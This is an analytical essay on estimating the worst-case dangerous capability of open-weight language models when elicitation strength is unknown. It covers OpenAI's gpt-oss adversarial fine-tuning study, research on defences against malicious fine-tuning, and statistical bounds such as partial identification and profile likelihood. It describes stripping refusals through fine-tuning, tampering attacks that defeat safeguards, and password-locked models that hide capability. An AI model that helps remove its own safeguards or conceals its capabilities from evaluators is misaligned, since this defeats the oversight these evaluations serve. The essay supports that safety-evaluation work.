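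Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The main tests were capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. After training on 264 challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, the model did slightly better on the professional ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. It also tried five "cyber ranges", small simulated networks that require a longer chain of steps. Every model scored zero on these unless it received hints, o3 included. (Five environments are very few. By the Wilson interval, no successes in five is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43% on environments of that kind.)

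Wallace and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly through general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such general skills, and some more training on security exercises didn't fix these mistakes.

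The researchers then tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity score. They trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger model, and they had it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of the additional methods gained more than four percentage points, and luck can produce a gain of roughly that size. On a test with 200 tasks and a true success rate of 20%, the best of four equally good methods would beat their average by about 3 points.

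A real attacker can also repeat an exploit until it works. To estimate how far this would get them, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α).

Here *p* is the success rate on a single attempt. α equals 1 if attempts are independent, but it is lower, and retrying helps less, if the model tends to fail on the same challenges in the same way. By this curve, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

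Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate, and extrapolations of this type are very sensitive to α. With *p* = 20%, reaching 75% takes 7 attempts when α is 1, 97 when it is 0.4, and 441 when it is 0.3. The figure of 367 attempts is most useful for a budget claim, because whether that many are practical depends on the attacker. Somebody searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on their own machines could make 367 attempts, but somebody trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

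The researchers list several ways in which they may have missed the model's full capability:

- The training sets were small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. They included many cryptography challenges but no real-world vulnerabilities that were unknown to the software's makers.
- The model had only a basic browser or command line. Other researchers have got better results from scaffolds that keep track of progress and delegate parts of the job, and specialised security software might also help.
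- Many harmful abilities depend on knowledge more than reasoning. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's original training data, and an attacker could train the model on it again.

There is a little evidence on the last of these. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss but not the data for o4-mini, another of its models. The two models did about equally well on biology after the same training to reduce refusals. Wallace and colleagues infer that putting such data back may not give attackers an easy gain in capability. But they compared two different models and did not try restoring the data.

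### Two conclusions that lean in opposite directions

The study supports the relative conclusion that gpt-oss adds little biological risk to what existing open-weight models already allow. (In cybersecurity, the only comparison was with o3.) It also supports the absolute conclusion that the fine-tuned model is below High. If elicitation was incomplete, these conclusions are wrong in different directions.

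OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model to be dangerous. It did not do the same to the DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen models, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimate what those models could do in the worst case. Using the simple model in which a score is θ·*e*, the ratio of two models' scores is

score A / score B = (θ_A / θ_B) · (*e*_A / *e*_B).

If A has had strong elicitation and B hasn't, the last factor is above 1 and A looks more dangerous relative to B than it is. Suppose A is the model in our example, which scores 20% after fine-tuning with an *e* of 0.8, and B is a rival that scores 18% without any fine-tuning, with an *e* of 0.5. A scores 2 points higher, but its target capability is 25% and B's is 36%, so B was already the better choice for someone who wanted a dangerous model.

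This makes the relative conclusion fairly safe. If gpt-oss seems to add little risk even with an unfair advantage, it would probably seem to add even less in a fair comparison. The argument requires that *e* was higher for gpt-oss than for its rivals, which is likely where fine-tuning brought large gains, as on some of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues also included Perplexity Deep Research, reportedly built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing added, to get some idea of how a rival would perform with better tools.

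The absolute conclusion has no such margin. Suppose a model becomes too dangerous to release when its target capability reaches 22%. Model A's score of 20% is below this threshold, but its target capability of 25% is above it. Every method the researchers didn't try makes this error more likely.

Newer models and training methods also affect the two conclusions differently. The comparison with open-weight models is from August 2025, and all three of those models now have successors or stronger competitors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model with Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. As better open models appear, gpt-oss adds less to the risk they already pose, but its target capability doesn't fall, and the score that an attacker can reach with it may rise as tools and training methods improve.

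OpenAI's statement that every model it had tested was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity also reflects the models that existed at the time. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recounts Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Anyone repeating the gpt-oss study today would need a new standard of comparison. Wallace and colleagues foresaw a related problem with relative conclusions. Each release in a series could add only a little to the one before, yet together they could carry open-weight models past the danger level, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

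### The luckiest of twenty runs

The best score found can be too high as well as too low. Picking the highest of several noisy results favours those that were raised by chance.

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model in 20 slightly different ways, and all 20 versions have a true success rate of 20%. Each takes a test of 200 tasks, with independent luck. The average version solves 40 tasks, with a standard deviation of

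√(200 · 0.2 · 0.8) ≈ 5.7 tasks.

The highest of 20 such results is typically a bit less than two standard deviations above the average. Here the expected highest score is about 51 tasks, or 25%. An evaluator who reports only the highest score would overstate the success rate by 5 percentage points, even though they carried out every run honestly.

Choosing the best of many runs also makes the confidence interval less reliable. Section 1 treated the lower end of the Wilson interval as a reasonable lower bound for θ. For a single run, this lower end is above the true rate in only about 2% of studies, but for the best of 20 runs, this happens in about 38%. If the 40 solved tasks in our example were the best result of 20 equally good runs, the true rate would probably be close to 15%, so the best score found would not be a reliable lower bound either.

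The example is somewhat extreme. When all the runs use the same 200 tasks, part of the luck comes from which tasks are on the test, and that part raises or lowers all the scores together. Only the luck that differs between runs inflates the best score. If that luck accounted for half the variance, the expected best score would be 47 or 48 tasks. The inflation also shrinks when some methods are truly better than others. If one method's true success rate is 30% and the other nineteen are at 10%, the best method will almost always score highest, and its score will be about right.

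The remedy is to choose the best version on one set of tasks, then test it once on tasks that played no part in the choice. In our example, the winner with 51 successes would on average solve 40 of 200 new tasks, and the ordinary interval would be valid again. OpenAI's cybersecurity study did this, using the public benchmark Cybench to decide when to stop training and keeping the professional challenges for the final evaluation. This works only if nobody uses the final set to choose between methods, for example by trying four more on it and reporting the best.

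### The methods nobody tried

A fresh test set does not correct the opposite error, which is underestimating the capability. It gives an unbiased score for the method the evaluator chose, but it can't show how an untried method would have scored. Suppose the target capability is 40% and the best of the 20 fine-tuned versions has an *e* of 0.5. On the first test, luck might raise its score to 25%. A second test would correct this to about 20%, which is further from 40%, and a third test with 10,000 tasks would measure the same 20% very precisely.

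The sizes of the two errors are also largely unrelated. An evaluator can calculate the effect of luck from the number of runs and tasks, but has no similar way to calculate the effect of the missing methods. The evaluator therefore can't assume that the errors roughly cancel.

Research on tamper resistance, which tries to build models that stay safe when an attacker fine-tunes them, provides some evidence about untried methods. Evaluators of these defences have the same problem as evaluators of capability. If a model still can't do something dangerous after the attack, either the ability is gone or the attack was too weak.

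Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that defences which had looked durable in their developers' own tests could fail after small changes to the attack, such as different training settings. Those defences are now old, but the same problem applies to capability tests. If changing a setting can turn a failed attack into a successful one, an evaluator's failure with one setting is weak evidence of what an attacker would achieve with another.

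Che, Casper and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They attacked models from which other researchers had tried to remove harmful knowledge. Some attacks changed only the prompt, while others changed the model's weights or activations. The success of the attacks on weights and activations predicted the success of held-out prompt attacks, and usually overestimated it. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model thoroughly may therefore be able to estimate what users could get from it by prompting alone. The result doesn't extend to attackers who fine-tune the model better than the evaluator did. Che and colleagues also found that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo the best methods for removing knowledge.

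*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a defence's measured strength depends on who attacks it. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. (A step can use more than one example, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between these numbers.) Even if a defence survives thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it, far less than the budget OpenAI assumed.

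Casper and colleagues consider it computationally prohibitive to try every fine-tuning attack, because even one standard type varies in its data, learning rate, length and algorithm. Researchers also don't yet know which attacks an evaluation needs to include. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode with continued training, the attacker controls all of these fine-tuning choices, including the number of training steps. A defence that holds through the evaluator's last training step may therefore fail soon afterwards. The attacker needs the model to remain fluent and useful, so an attack that removes refusals but ruins the model doesn't count as a success.

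Maximising the score is still useful, because each successful method raises the lower bound on the model's capability, provided the evaluator checks it on fresh tasks. The best score found can also support a claim about what can be elicited within a given budget. OpenAI's study makes a fairly good case for such a claim about adversaries with less skill and money than OpenAI. The case is weaker for attackers who have real-world exploits to train on or a better scaffold, since the study lists both as omissions.

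### Later releases and current guidance

Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Most technical reports for such models don't mention tampering.

A later example is Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The company's assessment combined internal tests, work by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to elicit worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. Like OpenAI's conclusion, this one is relative, so it again matters whether the rival models had equally strong elicitation. According to the model card, the company used versions with suppressed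 refusals to estimate the model's latent capability in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Suppressing refusals corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's procedure, before the training in particular domains.

Guidance now goes further than common practice. In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), a Chinese AI safety organisation and a developer of open-weight models, call adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model or its tools. They also point out that once a professional team has stripped a model of its safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it. A developer who assumes a weak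 adversary because most users are unskilled would therefore choose too small a budget for the tests.

The framework says that ordinary tests show only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". The second claim is too strong. Work by Che and colleagues gives some support for treating the result of a simulated attack as an upper bound on what people who can only write prompts could elicit, but it is still only a lower bound on what an attacker with a better method could elicit. Concordia AI and Z.AI seem aware of the problem, since they ask developers to cover eight kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning to merging the model with others. They also say that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models and that developers' reports should reflect this.

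### A high quantile instead of a maximum

A less strict approach is to estimate what good developers usually achieve with a comparable model instead of the worst case. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. Most of these are versions of a smaller number of base models that different people fine-tuned in different ways. For any amount of computation used in the original training, the researchers estimate the score that 98% of the resulting models fall below. They call this line a capability boundary.

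They avoid the maximum because a few models always have unusually high scores. The maximum also keeps rising as more models join the sample, even if all of them are equally good. If 5,000 models all had a true success rate of 20% on a test of 200 tasks, the best would score about 31% by luck. The 98th percentile would be 26%, and it would stay there if the sample grew to 50,000 models. Noise still inflates the 98th percentile, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of models.

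To find the boundary, Zhang and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve. If *z* is the logarithm of the original training compute, the boundary is

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + β*z*)),

where the e is the mathematical constant and not elicitation strength. The curve starts at *y*₀, never falls as compute increases, and levels off at *y*₀ + *L*. Ordinary curve fitting would put it through the middle of the points. Here, a model above the curve costs 49 times as much in the fitting as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models remain above it.

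For models trained with 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations, the boundary is at 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The researchers tested the reliability of such figures by fitting the boundary to models from one period and applying it to models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the boundary kept rising as developers found better ways to train models whose original training had used the same amount of compute.

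The study also compares the boundary with the scores of base models, which have not been fine-tuned. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. The gap an evaluator needs to worry about therefore depends heavily on the skill.

Suppose in our example that the boundary for models with the same training compute is 35%. A score of 20% is well short of what others have achieved, so the evaluator has good reason to suspect that elicitation was weak. Dividing 20% by 35% gives 0.57. This ratio compares the model with the best of its peers rather than with its own target capability, so it may be a poor estimate of *e*. The model might be worse than its peers, or all of them might be capable of 50%, in which case the ratio is too high.

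Zhang and colleagues say that the boundary describes the models they observed. If some underrepresented group of models or training methods consistently does better at the same compute, the true boundary is higher than their estimate. They would notice a new method only after too many new models had exceeded the old boundary. That may be good enough for a developer planning a training budget, but for a decision about releasing weights, the warning would come after attackers already had the model.

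The approach also needs thousands of scores on the same test. Public leaderboards provide them for mathematics and general knowledge, but there is no comparable record for tests of dangerous skills. Few of the people who submit models to leaderboards have spent a million dollars trying to make a model better at building weapons. Even if someone could estimate a boundary for dangerous skills from such models, it would probably be lower than the scores that the kind of attacker in OpenAI's study could reach.

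## How does a worst-case bound over unknown strength work?

To find a worst-case bound, the evaluator starts with the score they already have, states a range that *e* must lie in, and works out which target capabilities could have produced that score at some *e* in the range. The highest of these is the worst case. Unlike the best-found score, this bound doesn't depend on finding a better way to elicit the capability.

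In the running example, the model solves 40 of 200 tasks, and the 95% interval for its success rate under the evaluator's own setup is 15.0% to 26.1%. If the evaluator knew *e*, they could divide both ends by it to get an interval for θ. That would give 15% to 26% if *e* is 1, 19% to 33% if it is 0.8, and 30% to 52% if it is 0.5. Since they don't know *e*, they calculate the interval for every value in the range and report the union of these intervals, meaning every θ that appears in at least one of them. For *e* between 0.5 and 1, the union runs from 15% (the lower end at *e* = 1) to 52% (the upper end at *e* = 0.5).

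If *e* can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the union is 15% to 100%. The upper end reaches 100% once *e* falls to 0.26. The score rules out an *e* below about 0.15, because even a model that could do every task would then be unlikely to solve 40, but the remaining values of *e* still include some that put the upper end at 100%. Only the lower end is informative, and it is the same 15% as in the naive interval.

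### Testing one capability at a time

The same bound can come from a series of tests. For any pair of θ and *e*, the p-value is the probability of a score at least as far from the expected one as the observed score, if that pair were true. A low p-value counts against the pair. Each candidate θ belongs to many pairs, one for every *e* in the range, and the evaluator rejects it only if the largest of the p-values is below 5%. With *e* between 0.5 and 1, this works out as follows:

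| Candidate θ | Best-fitting *e* | Expected successes | Largest p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 20 | 0.000002 | reject |
| 30% | 0.67 | 40 | 1 | keep |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50 | 0.10 | keep |
| 60% | 0.5 | 60 | 0.002 | reject |

A θ of 60% would need an *e* of 0.33 to fit the score exactly, which is outside the allowed range. Testing every θ this way gives 15% to 52% again.

Statisticians use this method for all kinds of nuisance parameters. In *PHYSTAT Informal Review*, a guide for physicists, Cousins and Wasserman (2024) require an interval to reach its stated coverage for every possible value of the nuisance parameter. Keeping each value of the parameter of interest whose largest p-value, across all nuisance values, is at least 5% gives at least 95% coverage, though they warn that the resulting sets can be large.

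If the true *e* lies in the stated range, one of the intervals the evaluator calculated uses it, though they can't tell which. That interval contains θ in 95% of studies, and the union includes it, so the union contains θ at least as often. If the true *e* lies outside the range, none of the intervals uses it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The union often covers θ much more than 95% of the time. Suppose θ is 25% and *e* is 0.8, but the evaluator allows for any *e* from 0.5 to 1. Fewer than one study in 10,000 would then produce an interval that misses θ. Coverage is this high because the union is wide enough to allow for an *e* as low as 0.5.

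### What more test tasks can't do

A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data would narrow it only to a set of values, which statisticians call the identified set. Surveys with missing answers are a standard example. If 80% of people respond and half of them say yes, the share of the whole population that would say yes is between 40% and 60%, depending on what the people who didn't respond would have said. Asking ten times as many people doesn't narrow that range if a fifth of them still don't respond.

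For a capability score, let *p* be the model's true success rate under the evaluator's setup, and let *f* be the floor, the lowest *e* that the evaluator allows. The identified set for θ runs

from *p* to *p*/*f*, or to 100% if *p*/*f* is higher.

With *p* = 20% and a floor of 0.5, the range is 20% to 40%. The confidence interval is wider, at 15% to 52%, because *p* is estimated from only 200 tasks. The next table gives the upper end of the confidence interval for several floors, assuming the model still solves 20% of the tasks on larger tests.

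| Floor on *e* | 200 tasks | 2,000 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 27% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 73% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a floor of 0.5 on *e*, adding tasks can never bring the upper end below 40%. Raising the floor to 0.8 lowers it to 33% with the same tasks. The upper end therefore depends more on the assumption about *e* than on the test, and an evaluator may do better to spend money on justifying a higher floor than on adding tasks.

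A related result concerns evaluators who want to report a single number with guaranteed accuracy. Skiredj, Skiredj and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Partially Identified Product Targets*, study a statistical model in which one part of the process is never observable, so several values of the target fit the same data. Suppose an evaluator has an identified set of 20% to 40% and wants an estimate within 5 percentage points of θ. Any number they choose is more than 5 points from at least one of 20% and 40%, and the data look the same in both cases. If the procedure may give a wrong answer in at most 5% of studies in each case, it can give an answer in at most 10% of studies. In the rest, it has to keep collecting data forever. Skiredj and colleagues therefore determine whether the requested accuracy is possible before they consider how much data it would require.

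### Covering the true value instead of the whole set

The union for *e* between 0.5 and 1 is slightly wider than it needs to be if it only has to contain the true value. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish intervals built to contain the whole identified set, as in earlier methods, from intervals built to contain only the true value. The true value is easier to cover because it can't be near both ends of a wide set at once.

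Suppose *e* is 0.5, so that θ is 40%, the top of the identified set. If an interval misses θ, it will almost certainly be too low. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, and here the allowance for intervals that are too high goes unused. Imbens and Manski therefore allow the full 5% at each end. In the Wilson formula, this replaces 1.96 standard errors with 1.645 and narrows the interval from 15.0–52.2% to 15.8–50.1%.

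This shortcut fails when the identified set is very narrow. If the evaluator were sure that *e* was at least 0.99, it would give 15.8% to 25.3%. That is narrower than the 15.0% to 26.1% for somebody who knows that *e* is exactly 1, so knowing less would produce a more precise answer. The true value is now close to both ends, errors on both sides count, and coverage can fall towards 90%. Imbens and Manski correct this by choosing the number of standard errors, *c*, to satisfy

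Φ(*c* + *w*/*s*) − Φ(−*c*) = 0.95.

Here *w* is the estimated width of the identified set, *s* is the larger of the standard errors of its two ends, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x* standard deviations. The value of *c* is 1.96 when the set is a single point and falls to 1.645 as the set widens. With a floor of 0.95, *c* is about 1.81. With a floor of 0.5, the set is 3.5 standard errors wide, and *c* is 1.645 to three decimal places.

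Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that the corrected interval relies on a strong, unstated assumption that the data can be used to estimate the width of the set unusually well when it is narrow. Capability scores meet this condition as long as they aren't close to zero, since the width is the score multiplied by (1/*f* − 1), a number the evaluator already has. The method is still used, for example in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), which includes a later adjustment by Stoye.

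If *e* can be anything from 0 to 1, the upper end is 100% and needs no margin for sampling error. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) treats the reverse case, where the lower end is certain to be zero, and adds a margin only at the upper end. Here only the lower end needs a margin, so a score of 40 out of 200 gives a range of 15.8% to 100%.

All of these savings are small. They reduce the allowance for sampling error, which was never the main source of width.

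### Could a better method give a narrower interval?

A theorem from June 2026 shows that a worst-case bound over unknown strength couldn't work without more information. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers language models that label texts, for example as toxic or harmless. A researcher wants to know the true share of toxic texts but doesn't know how often the models make mistakes. The labels could be unrelated to the truth, in which case they would look the same whether 5% or 95% of the texts were toxic.

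A method that guarantees 95% coverage must achieve it in this case too, so whatever the labels look like, it must include each possible share in at least 95% of studies. It can leave out 0% in at most 5% of studies and 100% in at most another 5%. If it always reports an interval, that interval must therefore run from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of studies. This applies to every such method, because the proof uses only the coverage guarantee.

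The same argument applies to the 40 solved tasks. If *e* is unrestricted, a θ of 20% with an *e* of 1 produces the same data as a θ of 100% with an *e* of 0.2. Any valid 95% interval must contain each of these values of θ in at least 95% of studies, so it must contain both, and everything between them, in at least 90%. An evaluator who regularly reports narrower intervals has either assumed something about *e* or is reporting intervals without 95% coverage.

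A useful assumption has to contain a number. Chen and colleagues show that assuming toxic texts are at least as likely as harmless ones to be labelled toxic still allows the two to be equally likely. Assuming that fine-tuning never makes a model worse likewise leaves *e* free to take any value. But if the models label at least a share *a* of the toxic texts as toxic, the true share of toxic texts is at most the share labelled toxic divided by *a*. The earlier calculation, 20%/0.5 = 40%, has the same form, with solved tasks in place of labelled texts and the floor on *e* in place of *a*.

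Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, which is why Chen and colleagues lose the lower end of the interval too. Capability tests are usually less prone to this error, because it is hard to solve a difficult task by mistake. But if a flaw in the grading let the model pass 5% of the tasks it can't do, the lower end of the identified set would, by the same theory, fall from 20% to about 16%.

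Chen and colleagues also show how the bound loosens when the detection rate has to be estimated from data. Experts had checked 1,000 texts and found 65% of them toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of the texts toxic and caught 79.5% of the toxic ones, which puts the upper bound on the toxic share at 70.7%. Because the 79.5% is an estimate, a more cautious calculation uses its lower confidence limit of 75.5%, which raises the bound to 74.4%. Claude-2 caught only 34.5% of the toxic texts, and using the lower confidence limit raised its bound from 79% to 91%. The calculation divides by the detection rate, so uncertainty about that rate matters more when the rate is low. For capability scores, this means that weak elicitation loosens the bound even when the evaluator has measured how weak it was.

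### Using a separate measurement of *e*

The statisticians Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed a general way to use such measurements in 1994. They considered it wasteful to search for the largest p-value over every value of a nuisance parameter when the data make most of those values implausible. Their method has three steps:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a small error rate β.
2. Calculate a confidence set for the nuisance parameter that misses the true value with probability at most β.
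3. Find the largest p-value within that set, and add β to it.

Adding β accounts for the chance that the set misses the true *e*. Suppose the evaluator rejects a θ when the total is at most 5%. If the set contains the true *e*, they reject the true θ only when its p-value is at most 5% − β, which happens with probability at most 5% − β. If the set misses, they may also reject the true θ, but the set misses with probability at most β, so the overall chance of rejecting the true θ is at most 5%.

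One of their examples compares 14 successes in 47 trials with 48 in 283. The nuisance parameter is the success rate that the two groups would share if there were no difference between them. The largest p-value over all possible rates is 0.061, but it occurs at extreme rates that the data contradict. The largest p-value within a 99.9% confidence set is 0.036, and adding 0.001 gives 0.037, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis of no difference at the 5% level.

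In that example, the same data provide both the test and the confidence set. The 40 solved tasks provide too little information about *e* for this, so the evaluator needs a separate study, such as an experiment on model organisms. Suppose that study gives an estimate for *e* of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10. A 99% confidence set for *e* then runs from 0.80 − 2.58 × 0.10 ≈ 0.54 up to 1, since *e* can't be higher. This uses 1% of the allowed error and leaves 4%, so the evaluator uses a 96% interval for the model's success rate, which is 14.8% to 26.4%. Dividing the lower end by 1 and the upper end by 0.54 gives an interval for θ of about 15% to 49%.

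Treating the estimate of 0.80 as exact would give a range of 19% to 33%. The difference comes almost entirely from the uncertainty about *e*. Halving the standard error of *e* would lower the upper end from 49% to 39%, about as much as giving the model ten times as many tasks.

The upper end of the interval also depends on β. Berger and Boos suggest very small values such as 0.1%, which would extend the set for *e* down to 0.47 and raise the upper end to 55%. A β of 2.5% would lower the upper end to 47%. Evaluators have to choose β in advance, because trying several values and reporting the narrowest interval would invalidate the coverage.

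The method also assumes that the organisms and the real model respond to fine-tuning in the same way, and the standard error of 0.10 doesn't account for any difference between them. If the real model has an *e* of 0.25, then θ is 80%, and the interval would almost never contain it.

### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Somebody deciding whether to release a model may find a range of 15% to 52% of little use and a range of 15% to 100% useless. If *e* is unrestricted, the upper end is 100% whatever the score, because even a model that can do every task would score 0 out of 200 if elicitation failed completely. No test result could therefore show that a model is safe.

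The usual reply to complaints about the interval's width is that the evaluator doesn't know the strength. The theorem from Chen and colleagues makes this reply hard to dismiss, since it rules out a narrower interval from the same information. The naive interval of 15% to 26% is just the worst-case bound with a floor of 1, though it looks more useful. According to Cousins and Wasserman, particle physicists generally tolerate intervals that cover the true value too often but reject those that clearly cover it too seldom. A developer who stands to lose a year's revenue over a harmless model may weigh those errors differently, but should then say so instead of claiming 95% coverage.

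The reply works only if the range for *e* reflects what the evaluator knows. An evaluator who has removed a model's refusals, fine-tuned it carefully and tried the same procedure on several organisms has good reason to doubt that *e* is 0.01. A range from 0 to 1 ignores that work and overstates the evaluator's ignorance. Most evaluators know something about *e*, but not enough to defend a particular floor.

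Even a wide interval can settle some decisions. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 10%, an interval of 15% to 52% is enough to require them. If the threshold is 60%, the model is below it. A threshold of 35% leaves the question open. With a floor of 0.5, even unlimited tasks would leave the upper end at 40%, so only better evidence about *e*, not a longer test, could show that the model is below 35%.

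The width is also much less of a problem for models that score close to zero. If the model had solved none of the 200 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate would end at 1.9%. With a floor of 0.5, the upper limit for θ would be 3.8%, and even with a floor of 0.1 it would be 19%. However, very low scores also give the most reason to doubt the floor, because a score of zero can be a sign of failed elicitation, as it was when gpt-oss refused to answer one of OpenAI's biology tests.

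### A floor that disappears from the headline

Suppose an evaluator uses a floor of 0.5 because other reports do. In the body of the report, the evaluator correctly states that θ is between 15% and 52% if *e* is at least 0.5, but the summary gives the model's worst-case capability as 52%. A newspaper or a minister's briefing then repeats the summary, and its readers don't learn that the figure depends on an assumption about elicitation.

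If the true *e* is 0.25, the model's target capability is 80%, and the interval would almost never include it, despite its stated 95% coverage. The naive interval fails in the same way, but readers may be more cautious about it because it isn't described as a worst case. A longer test would make the error worse, since with 2,000 tasks the upper end would fall to 44%.

Whether a floor of 0.5 is cautious depends on the model and the tasks. Le and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered nearly all the capability of ordinary password-locked models. A convention based on those results could fail badly on a model like the circuit-broken one they also tested.

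Conventions also let an evaluator choose the floor after seeing the score. With a threshold of 35%, a floor of 0.7 puts the model's upper limit at 37%, and a floor of 0.8 puts it at 33%. Both floors are round numbers that an evaluator could defend. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to take such numbers from lower confidence limits, estimated on data not used for the main result. This removes most of the freedom to choose, but it requires a relevant study.

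If no such study exists, the evaluator can avoid choosing a floor. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, faces a similar problem in social science, where causal conclusions depend on assumptions that may fail for some of the people studied. He plots the bounds on the effect as a curve, covering every share of the population that might violate an assumption. He also reports a robustness value, the smallest share at which the data no longer determine whether the effect is positive or negative.

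For a capability score, the curve would show the upper limit on θ, here 26.1% divided by the floor, for every floor from 0 to 1. The counterpart of the robustness value is the floor at which the upper limit equals the threshold. With a threshold of 35%, this is 26.1/35 ≈ 0.75. The evaluator can then report that the model is below the threshold if *e* is more than about 0.75, and readers can judge whether the elicitation was that good. The separate study in the earlier example wouldn't establish that it was, because its estimate is 0.80 but its confidence set extends down to 0.54.

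## How does profile likelihood treat the unknown strength?

With profile likelihood, the evaluator finds the elicitation strength that best fits the data for each candidate θ, then compares that fit with the best fit across all pairs of θ and strength. Particle physicists routinely use the method for a similar problem. They want to know how many events of a given kind occurred, but their detector registers only a share of them, and they know that share only approximately.

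If *L*(θ, *e*) is the likelihood from the running example, the profile likelihood is

*L*ₚ(θ) = the maximum of *L*(θ, *e*) over all allowed values of *e*.

The evaluator measures how much worse a candidate fits than the best pair by

*W*(θ) = 2 · ln(*L* at the best-fitting pair / *L*ₚ(θ)).

*W* is zero for the candidate that fits best and grows as the fit gets worse. A 95% interval consists of every θ for which *W* is at most 3.84. Equivalently, a candidate is included if its best likelihood is at least 15% of the overall maximum.

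Herold, Ferreira and Heinrich (2024), in *Profile Likelihoods in Cosmology*, explain where the threshold comes from. Suppose estimates of θ follow a bell curve around the true value, with standard error *s*. Then *W*(θ) equals the square of (estimate − θ)/*s*. At the true θ, this is the square of the estimate's error, measured in standard errors. That error is less than 1.96 standard errors in 95% of studies, so *W* at the true θ is below 1.96² = 3.84 in 95% of studies. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that *W* behaves this way in large samples for a wide class of models, whatever the true value of the nuisance parameter.

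In his half of the review by Cousins and Wasserman, Wasserman lists four conditions for Wilks's theorem: a large sample, a likelihood that varies smoothly with the parameters, a range of possible data that doesn't depend on the parameters, and a number of nuisance parameters that doesn't grow with the sample. *The Profiled Feldman–Cousins technique for confidence interval construction* (Acero, Acharya and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the NOvA neutrino experiment, adds two ways the theorem can fail. A parameter may be at the edge of its allowed range, or quite different parameter values may fit the data equally well, and the running example has both problems.

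### Every capability from 20% to 100% fits equally well

Suppose the evaluator knows only that *e* lies between 0 and 1. For every θ from 20% to 100%, some *e* then predicts a success rate of exactly 20% (for a θ of 40%, it is 0.5), so *W* is zero and the profile is flat over that range. The profile falls only for θ below 20%, where even an *e* of 1 predicts a success rate under 20%. *W* reaches 3.84 at a θ of 14.9%, so the interval runs from 14.9% to 100%.

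This is the worst-case answer from the previous section, apart from a rounding difference between the Wilson formula and the likelihood ratio. The two agree because both the profile interval and the union of intervals include a candidate if at least one allowed *e* makes it fit well enough. With a floor of 0.5 on *e*, the profile is flat from 20% to 40% and the interval ends at 51.8%, compared with 52.2% for the union.

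Reporting only the peak can mislead readers. Fitting software usually returns a single best pair, and on a flat profile that pair depends on where the search began. A search that starts at *e* = 1 may stop at a θ of 20%, and one that starts at *e* = 0.5 may stop at 40%. Either number would look like an estimate in a report, although every other value on the flat stretch fits the data equally well. An evaluator who plots the whole profile will see that it is flat.

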